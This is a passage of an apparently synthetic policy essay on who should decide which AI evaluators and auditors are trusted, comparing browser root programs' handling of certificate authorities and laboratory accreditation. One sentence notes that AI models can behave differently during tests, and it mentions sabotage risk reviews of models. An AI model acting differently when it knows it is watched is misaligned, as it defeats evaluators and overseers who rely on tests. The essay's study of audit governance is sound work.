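# Who should decide which AI evaluators and auditors are trusted

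## What AI evaluators and auditors do, and what it means to trust one

AI evaluators are organisations that test what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. AI auditors check a developer's practices or claims against written criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the developer's own published commitments. Until recently, both worked mostly at the invitation of a few developers. Now lawmakers have begun to require their work (Illinois requires yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028), and business customers and insurers also have reasons to want an outside assessment. All of them must decide whose assessment counts. The Illinois statute requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent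 Verification Organizations*, found that it does not give any authority the job of deciding who meets those requirements.

A gatekeeper decides which AI evaluators and auditors are trusted. It can be a state agency, a company, a profession or an accreditation body, which formally recognises others as competent to do specific tests or audits. Gatekeepers matter because some people, called relying parties, act on an evaluator's word without being able to check it. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system cannot rerun the safety tests.

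### Testing, compliance and adequacy

"Independent assessment" can mean at least three different jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because outsiders have done or promised some version of each.

One job of evaluators and auditors is to test the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), does this regularly. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 among METR's reports on what models can do autonomously. The work takes machine-learning engineers who know how to draw out a model's full abilities. It also takes access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum at generous rights to query the system from outside. Stronger conclusions need more access, such as to a version of the model without its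 safety guardrails, which shows how bad things could get if the guardrails failed. The paper's example of a modest finding is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a finding reveals very little about the company behind the system. This matters because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out, many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

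A compliance review checks whether an AI company does what its frontier AI framework promises. Most leading developers publish such a framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) described how one might work. The reviewer would read organisation charts, internal reports and system documentation, interview staff, and in a thorough review inspect the company's monitoring systems and code. This is closer to an accountant's or investigator's work than to an engineer's. The hard part is turning loosely worded promises into requirements that a person can check, and then finding out whether the company met them.

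A company can comply fully with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. A compliance reviewer could never find a breach of that line, because "may" requires nothing. Deciding whether it should say "must" is part of the third job, assessing adequacy, which means judging whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would keep the risks down. That takes knowledge of how the harms could come about and a view on how much risk is too much. Outsiders can do part of this job from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored frameworks against a set list of criteria. The rest needs inside information. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on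 the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company gave it an unredacted copy and other material, but the review still started from Anthropic's own argument. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They guess that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more.

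Few organisations have the skills for all of this. Homewood and colleagues rated six types of firm as possible compliance reviewers:

| Type of firm | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
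| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type scores high on both AI and compliance, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. The ratings date from May 2025, and METR, at least, has since had more practice reviewing company documents. Anyone relying on an evaluator still needs to know which job it did. METR had to correct the record about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that this work was informal piloting or research collaboration under a confidentiality agreement, and that nobody should say METR had "audited" either model.

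### The chain of trust

A relying party believes a developer's safety claim because an evaluator has checked it. It believes the evaluator because a gatekeeper has accepted the evaluator, and it believes the gatekeeper, if it does, because somebody oversees the gatekeeper. Anthropic is currently both developer and gatekeeper, since it applies its own criteria to the organisation that will judge it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access, and sets out these criteria, which are sensible and include expertise and independence.

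Kalkar and colleagues propose that individual evaluators hold a professional certificate, and that an accrediting body accredit whoever issues the certificates. That still leaves the question of who vouches for the accrediting body. The chain of vouching has to end at something that relying parties will accept without anyone else vouching for it, and there are four plausible candidates.

Law is the most familiar source of authority for deciding which auditors to trust. A legislature creates the body that decides, courts hear complaints about it, and its authority does not depend on anyone's good opinion of its technical work. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine cases, including nuclear cybersecurity, where public bodies both judge the audits and check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI whose standards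 would need final government approval. A legal mandate settles who decides, but it does not make the decisions good, and most governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who understand frontier models.

Under competition, relying parties that distrust one gatekeeper or evaluator can turn to another, which gives each a reason to protect its reputation. But when the party being assessed chooses the evaluator, it can pick the one most likely to give a favourable result, a practice called auditor shopping. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on these ratings, and the agencies' official status did not prevent the shopping.

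Public evidence can also end the chain, because anyone with the skill can then check the evaluator's work directly. METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, but some of the evidence behind them has to stay private because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That private evidence is the reason for having an evaluator. Published evidence therefore makes it easier to spot careless work than to confirm that an assessment is sound.

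The last candidate is liability for false assurance, which gives auditors a reason to be careful even when no one is watching. It may also make them too cautious about what they assess. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records one commenter's view that auditors facing such liability should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would favour compliance reviews over judgements of adequacy, which are seldom yes-or-no. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors have far less capital than developers and might turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside opinion is most valuable.

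### What a gatekeeper decides

Gatekeepers decide whether to admit an evaluator, how to monitor it and when to remove it. Ideally, they admit it only for named kinds of work. In an example from Kalkar and colleagues, approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms should not carry over to cyber capabilities. For monitoring, Kalkar and colleagues would have the gatekeeper re-examine a mixture of randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones and any that draw credible complaints. Misconduct is the obvious ground for removal, but an Ohio bill would also allow it when an evaluator's methods become obsolete, which could happen quickly in AI, even to evaluators who have done nothing wrong.

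All three decisions depend partly on independence, meaning freedom from ties that would bias an evaluator's judgement. These ties can be financial, as when payment depends on the findings; personal, as when an evaluator or a close relative owns shares in the developer; or organisational, as when the developer owns or governs the evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out ownership or governance by developers, payment tied to findings, and other significant business between evaluator and developer.

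An evaluator can meet all of those criteria and still depend on somebody else to do its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to cover undue influence from whoever supplies the computing power and model access, and requires that an evaluator be able to repeat its tests and sustain its work. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international testing exercise in 2025, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the resources to run it never had more than partial independence.

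Capture means that a gatekeeper or auditor serves those it is meant to check. For example, Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and deference for letting commercial pressure override safety in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters. Concentration means that there are so few evaluators or gatekeepers that nobody can remove or challenge one without serious disruption. Financial auditing is close to this, since every company in the S&P 500 used one of the same four firms in 2017.

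### Why strict rules can backfire

Measures against capture can increase concentration among auditors. A rule of thumb from other fields treats a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. If a gatekeeper applied that rule to AI, an evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would fail, because each would supply 20 per cent. It would need seven such clients to pass, or eleven if each had to supply less than 10 per cent. There may not be that many frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. Share ownership raises a similar problem. Many of the people who understand frontier models own equity in the companies that build them, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding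 direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Capable evaluators were already in short supply in March 2024, when NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* found that their numbers lagged the pace of AI innovation. Anthropic had told the agency that talent was concentrated inside private AI labs. NTIA warned that demand for people who were both qualified and strictly independent could outstrip supply, and that overly stringent credentials could shrink the supply further, while looser standards might produce more auditors but worse audits. It hoped that certification programmes then getting started would help.

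The threat of removal is weaker when there are few evaluators. If a law requires every large developer to have an annual audit and only four organisations can do one, striking off the worst of them takes away a quarter of the country's capacity and may leave some developers unable to obey the law. The gatekeeper will therefore hesitate to remove an evaluator, and the evaluators will know it. Developers also gain leverage, because auditors in concentrated markets, as Homewood and colleagues observe, are especially anxious to keep large clients.

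### Why AI is harder to vouch for than a settled trade

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can show its competence by testing samples whose lead content someone else already knows. The method is well established, so the only question is whether the laboratory applies it well. In AI, the method is also in doubt. Kalkar and colleagues stress that applying a test correctly does not show that the test supports the conclusion, and they find that the institutions for establishing either point do not yet exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of developers' frameworks. Research is also often vague about who the auditor would be. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing integrated AI systems, found that over half of the documents specify no explicit auditor role.

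Any methods a gatekeeper approves will quickly become outdated. Standards bodies take years to revise their documents, while AI capabilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer updates its systems. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested, so an evaluator that was competent last year may now be measuring behavior that the model shows only during tests.

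The people who do evaluations are also hard to vouch for. They often share professional circles and ways of thinking about risk with developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues worry about a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny even without financial ties. A ban on evaluators owning shares in developers would not prevent this.

Access may be the most awkward problem because developers control it. They usually grant it through confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about working under these conditions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.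 METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices may have been reasonable. But a gatekeeper inspecting the report could not easily tell what METR had chosen to leave out.

Three older systems offer evidence on how gatekeepers handle similar problems. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' identities) their software will trust, which shows how private companies use the power to admit and remove such organisations. Laboratory accreditation is the most developed attempt to establish that an organisation is competent at a particular test. The oversight of financial audit firms is the closest match financially, because there too the audited company usually pays the auditor, and a handful of firms dominate the market.

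## How browser makers admit, watch and remove certificate authorities

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor intercepting the connection. Browsers rely on certificate authorities (CAs) for this. The bank creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one secret, and proves to a CA that it controls its web address, for instance by posting a code chosen by the CA at that address. The CA then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the address to the bank's public key. For most certificates, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the address, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of the bank's address can get a valid certificate for it.

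A browser accepts a CA's signature because the browser's maker has put that CA on a list called a root store. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program to decide which CAs to include. The relying parties are web users, and hardly any of them could name a CA.

Nearly every CA on the list can issue a certificate for any address in the world. Even if a bank buys from the most careful CA, the most careless one could still give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name. In October 2026 the Indian CA eMudhra came close to letting this happen. CAs sign websites' certificates with "intermediate" keys, which are certified by the root key on the browser's list. Each intermediate key should be a secret random number more than a hundred digits long, but eight of eMudhra's were tiny. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, worked them out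 from public information and found that one was the number 4. According to the public incident notice, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), anyone else who had noticed could have impersonated any website.

### Getting onto the list

CAs and browser makers agree their basic rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary industry body. Its Baseline Requirements cover how a CA must check who controls an address, how it must protect its keys, and how quickly it must revoke (cancel) a faulty certificate. A change needs the votes of two thirds of the CAs taking part and more than half of the browser makers. These rules are a minimum, and each browser maker adds its own conditions through its root program. In 2019 the CAs voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from about 27 months to about 13. A few months later, Apple announced that its software would reject longer-lived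 certificates anyway, and the CAs had to comply.

Mozilla asks an applicant to generate its root key in front of an auditor. The key can be no more than five years old when the CA applies, and audits must cover it continuously from the day it was created, so that no CA can submit a key with an unknown history. The CA then files its request in the Common CA Database, which the root programs share, and attaches its audit reports and certification practice statement. The statement is a public account of how the CA checks customers and protects its keys, and is comparable to an AI developer's frontier AI framework. The CA must also show that websites can get and renew its certificates automatically. Mozilla charges no fee for this process.

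Google's requirements are similar, but its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) also requires that a CA's presence on the list bring Chrome's users more value than risk. The main evidence of value is that real websites use the CA's certificates. A competent CA with hardly any customers has a weak case, since including it would add risk and help almost nobody. For the same reason, Google will allow each CA only two root certificates from September 2027.

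Once staff have verified an application, anyone can comment on it for six weeks. CCADB, the shared database, recently changed the format of these discussions but kept their length. After the comment period, Mozilla decides whether to admit the CA. It promises a public process, but under its policy it does not have to explain why it admitted or rejected a CA.

Admission is slow. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, listed 30 requests in March 2026, of which 25 were still at the first two stages, where the CA supplies information and Mozilla verifies it. One was in public discussion and one had recently won approval. eMudhra got through this careful process and won the browser makers' trust in 2018, helped by its record in the Indian government's Digital India programme, as Mithun MK recounts in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*. The faulty keys date from April 2025, so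 only later monitoring could have found them, not an examination in 2018.

### Auditing the authorities, and judging the auditors

Every CA on the lists needs a full audit at least once a year, by an auditor it chooses and pays. The audit must follow one of two schemes. WebTrust is the accounting profession's scheme, and the professional body CPA Canada maintains its criteria and register of practitioners. The other scheme uses standards from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, and its auditors come from accredited assessment firms. Google accepts ETSI audits only at its discretion. Both schemes require the auditor to examine how the CA operated over a whole period, because a CA could temporarily fix problems for a one-day visit. There can be no gaps between successive periods.

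The Baseline Requirements require auditors to be independent of the CA, skilled in the technology and in security auditing, and bound by law or a professional code of ethics. Auditors must also carry at least $1 million of professional liability insurance, unless they belong to a government's own audit agency. Mozilla also wants them to have experience in IT security or in auditing several CAs. WebTrust auditors must be on CPA Canada's register, and ETSI auditors must belong to a council of accredited assessment bodies and follow its code of conduct. Each report must name the lead auditor and describe the team's qualifications.

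Mozilla reserves the right to refuse audits from people who meet the formal qualifications and to accept audits from people who don't. If it finds a report inadequate, it can make the certificate authority pay for another audit of the same period, by a different firm if necessary.

Mozilla used this power in 2016. WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated signing method, and had concealed its purchase of another CA, StartCom. SecurityWeek counted over a dozen incidents in total. WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, and Mozilla concluded that it had missed problems it should have caught. Mozilla distrusted new certificates from WoSign and StartCom and announced that it would no longer accept audits from that office. It could do this without waiting for the accountancy profession to discipline anyone. The decision did not affect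 Ernst & Young's other offices, and the Hong Kong office could still audit ordinary companies.

Mozilla was lucky in that case, because it could see that the auditor had missed WoSign's faults only after other people discovered them. A root program can tell little about an auditor's work from a short public audit statement. Version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy, in force since July 2026, is meant to let Mozilla judge that work before anything goes wrong. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, CAs that serve websites must get a detailed report on what the auditor tested, when, how much of it, and with what results. The report can stay confidential, but the CA must be able to give it to Mozilla within 30 days of a request, and may not sign a contract with its auditor that would prevent this.

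Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) explains that the policy was revised because outsiders have to be able to understand and audit what CAs do. The new version therefore also bars CAs, from July 2027, from using vague expressions such as "periodically", "promptly" or "as appropriate" in their practice statements where they could reasonably give a number. Anthropic's promise that it "may" consult outside experts would be hard to justify under a rule like this. A gatekeeper can make compliance audits more meaningful by rejecting commitments worded so loosely that nobody could break them.

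### Evidence that anyone can check

The root programs do not rely on annual audits alone. A CA that breaks any rule, even harmlessly, must publish an incident report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. It must explain what happened and why, say what it will change, and answer questions from anyone. If it should have revoked certificates within a few days and did not, it must file a second report about the delay.

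The threshold for reporting is very low. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, reported itself in 2026 because its practice statement lacked a sentence promising to follow Google's policy. An employee posting as aaron (2026) wrote that staff had known about the requirement and tracked it, but had not made the change by the 15 June deadline. The omission put nobody in danger, but a root program that reads hundreds of these reports learns which CAs notice their own mistakes without outsiders having to point them out. That information is very useful when something serious happens.

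The other main source of evidence is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after a CA's false certificates went unnoticed for weeks in 2011. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-final copy to a public log. The log's operator adds the copy to a record in which nobody can delete or change an entry undetected, and returns a signed timestamp, which the CA includes in the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without such timestamps since 2018. Firefox followed on desktop computers with version 135, according to a thread on Mozilla's public discussion list, dev-security-policy. A forger who obtains a false certificate for a bank therefore can't use it in these browsers unless a copy is in a log where the bank can see it.

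A few organisations run the logs. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* names Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and DigiCert, and three of those four are or own CAs. But the operators do not need to be especially trustworthy, because outsiders can check that a log has not rewritten its history. In 2015, Google's staff used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested.

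Transparency logs also helped after the eMudhra discovery. They held no certificates issued by the eight weak intermediates between the intermediates' creation and the report, so attackers could not have used the intermediates against browsers that require log timestamps. Plenty of other software doesn't require them, and nobody knows whether attackers used the intermediates against it. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) relays the company's own account that a script error produced the weak keys and that the company had found no evidence of misuse.

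But openness did not lead to a quick discovery. The eMudhra certificates had been public for about 18 months, as iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* points out, and working out the keys took milliseconds. Audits are yearly, with no gaps allowed, so at least one should have covered part of that time. Hanno Böck, who develops a free tool that scans for faulty keys, nearly found one of the keys himself, as Böck (2026), *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, describes. In November 2025 another programmer suggested checking for this fault. Böck thought it a sensible idea and wrote a preliminary script that produced keys for the numbers up to 16, so one of eMudhra's private keys was already on his laptop. He was also regularly scanning the certificates of every CA in the shared database, but had not yet used those keys in the scans. The case is a strong argument for publishing evidence,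 but it also shows that publication only helps if somebody has the time and a reason to look.

### Fifteen years of removals

Browser makers have removed both small and very large CAs. The main cases are these:

| Authority | Decision | Main grounds | Certificates already issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (Netherlands) | August–September 2011 | Break-in and false certificates, which it concealed | Blocked at once |
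| WoSign and StartCom | October 2016 | False dates and a concealed takeover | Spared at first |
| Symantec (US) | 2017 | Years of wrongly issued certificates | Distrusted in two stages during 2018 |
| Entrust (US) | June 2024 | Repeated failures and unmet commitments | Spared until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary) | May 2025 | Repeated failures and unmet commitments | Spared until expiry |
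| eMudhra (India) | October–November 2026 | Guessable keys and unanswered questions | One root removed, the other phased out |

The failure of the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 changed the field. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar, and the major browsers all trusted it, when an intruder broke in that summer and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, which covered Google's sites, to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found important servers without antivirus software and one weak password that gave access to every machine that issued certificates. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers, who learned of it at the end of August, after an Iranian user asked publicly about a warning in Chrome. When Mozilla stopped trusting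 DigiNotar, it at first made an exception, at the Dutch government's request, for certificates DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch state's own root, but it withdrew the exception within days. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

Symantec was much harder to remove. Google's engineers noted in 2017 that it had issued more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in 2015, and that 42 per cent of certificate checks in Firefox involved one of its certificates. They had begun by investigating 127 suspicious certificates, and concluded that Symantec's partners had issued at least 30,000 over several years without proper supervision. Symantec called this exaggerated and acknowledged problems with only the 127. Because blocking Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, Google and Mozilla negotiated a timetable. Chrome stopped accepting the last certificates from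 Symantec's old systems in October 2018, about 19 months after Google's first proposal. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a minority stake in DigiCert.

Symantec's size delayed its removal but did not prevent it, which is encouraging for anyone worried that concentration makes removal impossible. The precedent may not fully apply to AI evaluators, though. One CA's certificate works just as well as another's, so Symantec's customers lost nothing lasting by moving, but an AI developer that lost its evaluator halfway through a six-month assessment might have to start again.

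Entrust is the most instructive case because no attacker had broken in and no false certificate had led to any known harm. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team explains its decision to stop trusting Entrust by citing six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after Entrust's own incident reports. The final run of trouble began in March 2024 with about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The omission mattered little for security, but Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates after it knew about them, then delayed revoking them to avoid inconveniencing its customers.

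Removing Entrust can seem a harsh penalty for bad paperwork, and it ended a business the company had run for decades, but it was justified because small breaches give evidence of how a CA would handle a large one before serious harm occurs. A CA that will not revoke 26,000 certificates when the rules plainly require it, because customers would complain, may well hesitate in a real emergency too. Waiting for a disaster would have defeated the purpose of root programs, which is to prevent one. Entrust had also received plenty of warnings. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, told the company that the decision was firm but that it might regain trust by showing genuine change. Mozilla announced its own distrust of Entrust a month after Google. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another CA, Sectigo, in early 2025.

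The removals of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock followed the same pattern, and Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) justifies them in almost the same words. Its reasoning is less satisfactory because it cites "patterns of concerning behavior" without listing them or distinguishing between the two companies, which had separate histories on separate continents. Readers have to piece the case together from old incident reports. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary from inside the industry, describes the removals as unsurprising and as another example of CAs failing to learn that they must provide more value than risk.

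Browser makers acted faster against eMudhra. A researcher called Wayne proved possession of the eight keys on 17 October 2026 by using each of them to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediates that day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. By 22 October eMudhra had announced that it was leaving the global certificate business, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). Google removed one of eMudhra's two roots and asked questions about the other. In November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would phase out the second root as well. Google had not found a bad key under it, but eMudhra had not given answers that convinced Google the danger was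 limited to the keys already known. A CA under suspicion therefore has to show that it is safe, and failing to answer questions counts against it.

By then the company had appointed KPMG to examine the incident, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). A review the company had commissioned itself could not settle the matter for the browser makers, who wanted direct answers in public.

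Many removals involve no misconduct. Google and Mozilla now drop any website root whose key is more than 15 years old, and Google is also removing roots that serve other purposes besides websites. Google removed three roots belonging to DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, under that rule on 1 July 2026, according to DigiCert's customer notice *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional, which had broken the same rule, said in a Mozilla Bugzilla report that it would accept a phase-out after 30 September and not ask for an exemption. Because roots routinely expire, even a CA that has done nothing wrong must periodically reapply with a new key and meet the current requirements. Expiry also gives everyone practice in moving websites from one root to another.

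### How to remove an authority without breaking the web

When a browser suddenly stops trusting a website's certificate, visitors see a full-page warning and most of them leave, though the website has usually done nothing wrong. If removing a certificate authority always had this effect, browser makers would seldom risk it.

When Google decides to distrust a CA, it stops trusting new certificates but continues to accept old ones. For Entrust, it set a cut-off of 11 November 2024. Certificates from before then kept working until they expired, and later ones triggered the warning. Website operators had four and a half months' notice, plus the remaining life of their existing certificate, to find another CA. Under its general policy, Google deletes the root from its list only when no valid certificates from before the cut-off remain. A company can override the decision on its own network.

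For this to work, the browser must know when the CA actually issued a certificate. In 2016 Mozilla had to rely on the dates WoSign wrote in its certificates, even though false dates were one of the reasons for removing it. Mozilla could only threaten to distrust WoSign completely if it caught more backdating. Certificate Transparency logs, though built for monitoring, have since made removal more practical, because Chrome now uses their timestamps, which the CA cannot forge.

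The method works faster as certificate lifetimes get shorter. When Google distrusted Entrust, a certificate could last 398 days. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. After that, the last certificates from a distrusted CA will expire within seven weeks of the cut-off.

Phasing out trust gradually is no use when attackers may already hold a key, because they could use it during the grace period. The browser maker then has to remove trust immediately and accept some damage. Two of the complaints attached to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) came from people who could not load Indian government websites, including the portal where small businesses register.

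### Concentration on both sides

Browser makers can do all this because their software sits between every user and every website. There may be no one in that position in AI, and on the web very few companies are. In early 2025 StatCounter, which estimates browser use from website traffic, put Chrome at about two thirds of browsing worldwide, Safari at a little under a fifth, and Firefox below 3 per cent. Apple's rules prevent Chrome on the iPhone from using Google's list, so Apple decides which CAs both browsers trust there. If Google and Apple both distrust a CA, it can hardly sell certificates for public websites.

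Mozilla has far more influence than its share of browsing suggests, because it lets anyone copy its root store and much other software does, including widely used versions of Linux and programming tools. People who use this software get Mozilla's judgement about which authorities to trust, but with weaker monitoring and slower removal. The notice about eMudhra lists more than twenty such products that needed their own updates, and some of those updates were still pending days after the browsers were safe. Many of these programs also do not check Certificate Transparency.

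CAs are concentrated as well. The web survey firm W3Techs found Let's Encrypt on more than half of the websites it examined in 2025. Removing it would be a far larger operation than removing Symantec. Its certificates last no more than 90 days, so even a phased removal would leave many millions of sites looking for a new CA within three months. Switching should get easier from March 2027, when Google will require every CA in Chrome to let websites obtain and renew all types of certificate by software. A site that has automated its renewals can often switch to another CA with a small change of settings, but the other CAs would still need the capacity to take on all of Let's Encrypt's sites. The equivalent for AI would be to make evaluators' methods and records portable enough for a successor to take over, which is harder.

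### Google's two roles

Browser makers are unelected but have broad discretion over which CAs to trust. Mozilla can remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason", and a CA that objects can appeal only to a committee of Firefox's own technical leaders. Google also acts at its "sole discretion". These American companies' decisions can affect foreign governments as well as businesses. When Google distrusted Chunghwa Telecom in 2025, Chrome, the world's most popular browser, was set to stop accepting the company's new certificates, including those that named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as issuer.

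Google also has a conflict of interest. It has run its own CA, Google Trust Services, since 2017, so whenever Chrome removes a CA, Google removes a competitor. Mozilla is not a perfectly independent check on this, because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla also helped to found another CA, Let's Encrypt.

There is no good evidence that Google has abused its position. Google Trust Services must follow the same published rules as other CAs and file public incident reports. The evidence against removed CAs comes mostly from reports they wrote themselves, and other root programs with different commercial interests also acted against Entrust and eMudhra. Google also listens to CAs about its rules. Chrome Security's *Chrome Root Program* (2025) records that 19 CAs made 98 comments on one draft policy, and that Google changed the text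 and consulted them again. But Google doesn't have to consult them, and the real test of its fairness would be a serious failure at Google Trust Services. Google has never had to decide in public whether to remove its own CA. A more cautious design would assign that decision to someone else in advance.

### The fight over Article 45

The European Union tried to limit the browser makers' power by law. EU member states already supervise companies that issue "qualified" website certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner as well as the site's address. Each state publishes a list of the companies it has approved. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to amend the eIDAS regulation, the EU's law on electronic identity, so that browsers would have to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity. Article 45 of the draft would also have kept browser makers from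 imposing their own extra requirements, so in effect they would have had to accept any CA on a government's list.

Supporters reasonably argued that a handful of foreign companies could put these CAs out of business without giving reasons, even though public authorities answerable to voters and courts had approved them. They also thought consumers should be able to see who was behind a website.

The browser makers replied that a browser which must trust a CA cannot protect its users when that CA fails. A single government could approve a CA that issued false certificates for any site in the world, and citizens of every other member state would have to trust it too. Mozilla campaigned against the text, and several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against it in November 2023. In 2013, for example, Google had discovered that a CA under the French government's cybersecurity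 agency had issued certificates for Google's addresses, and that someone had used them to inspect encrypted traffic on a private network. The agency called it human error, and Google restricted the agency's certificates to French domains. A strict version of Article 45 might have required Google to get the French authorities' consent for that restriction. As for displaying the owner's identity, Chrome and Firefox had both stopped showing it prominently in 2019, after research suggested that users ignored it.

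The law that the EU adopted in 2024 is a rather awkward compromise. Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, and may not impose mandatory requirements on them beyond those in the regulation. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach can take precautionary measures, but it has to notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it will ask the browser maker to end those measures. But the law's preamble preserves browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they think best. One of ETSI's technical designs uses this freedom by having the website use an ordinary certificate from an authority on the browser's own list for encryption, and a qualified certificate only to show who owns the site.

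On that reading, governments decide who may vouch for a company's name, and browser makers still decide who can vouch for the connection. Events so far fit this. Since the law came into force, Chrome has stopped accepting new website certificates from Netlock and scheduled the phase-out of Firmaprofesional, though both hold qualified status in the EU.

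## How testing laboratories are accredited under ISO/IEC 17025

A water company that relies on a laboratory's lead measurements usually leaves it to an accreditation body to judge the laboratory, whereas browser makers judge certificate authorities themselves. The accreditation body sends experts to watch the laboratory's staff at work and publishes a list of the tests the laboratory can do competently.

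### Who checks the laboratory, and who checks the checker

A laboratory seeking accreditation has to meet ISO/IEC 17025, a standard that ISO and the IEC last revised in 2017. ISO presents it as the international reference for laboratories that want to show they can deliver reliable results. The standard sets general conditions for good testing and leaves the methods to each field, so it applies equally to a laboratory that crushes concrete and one that analyses blood for drugs.

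A national accreditation body decides whether a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation body must itself follow ISO/IEC 17011, which covers its impartiality, its assessors' competence and how it reaches decisions. KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories*, for example, describes a South Korean government scheme that works under ISO/IEC 17011 and accredits laboratories to the Korean edition of ISO/IEC 17025.

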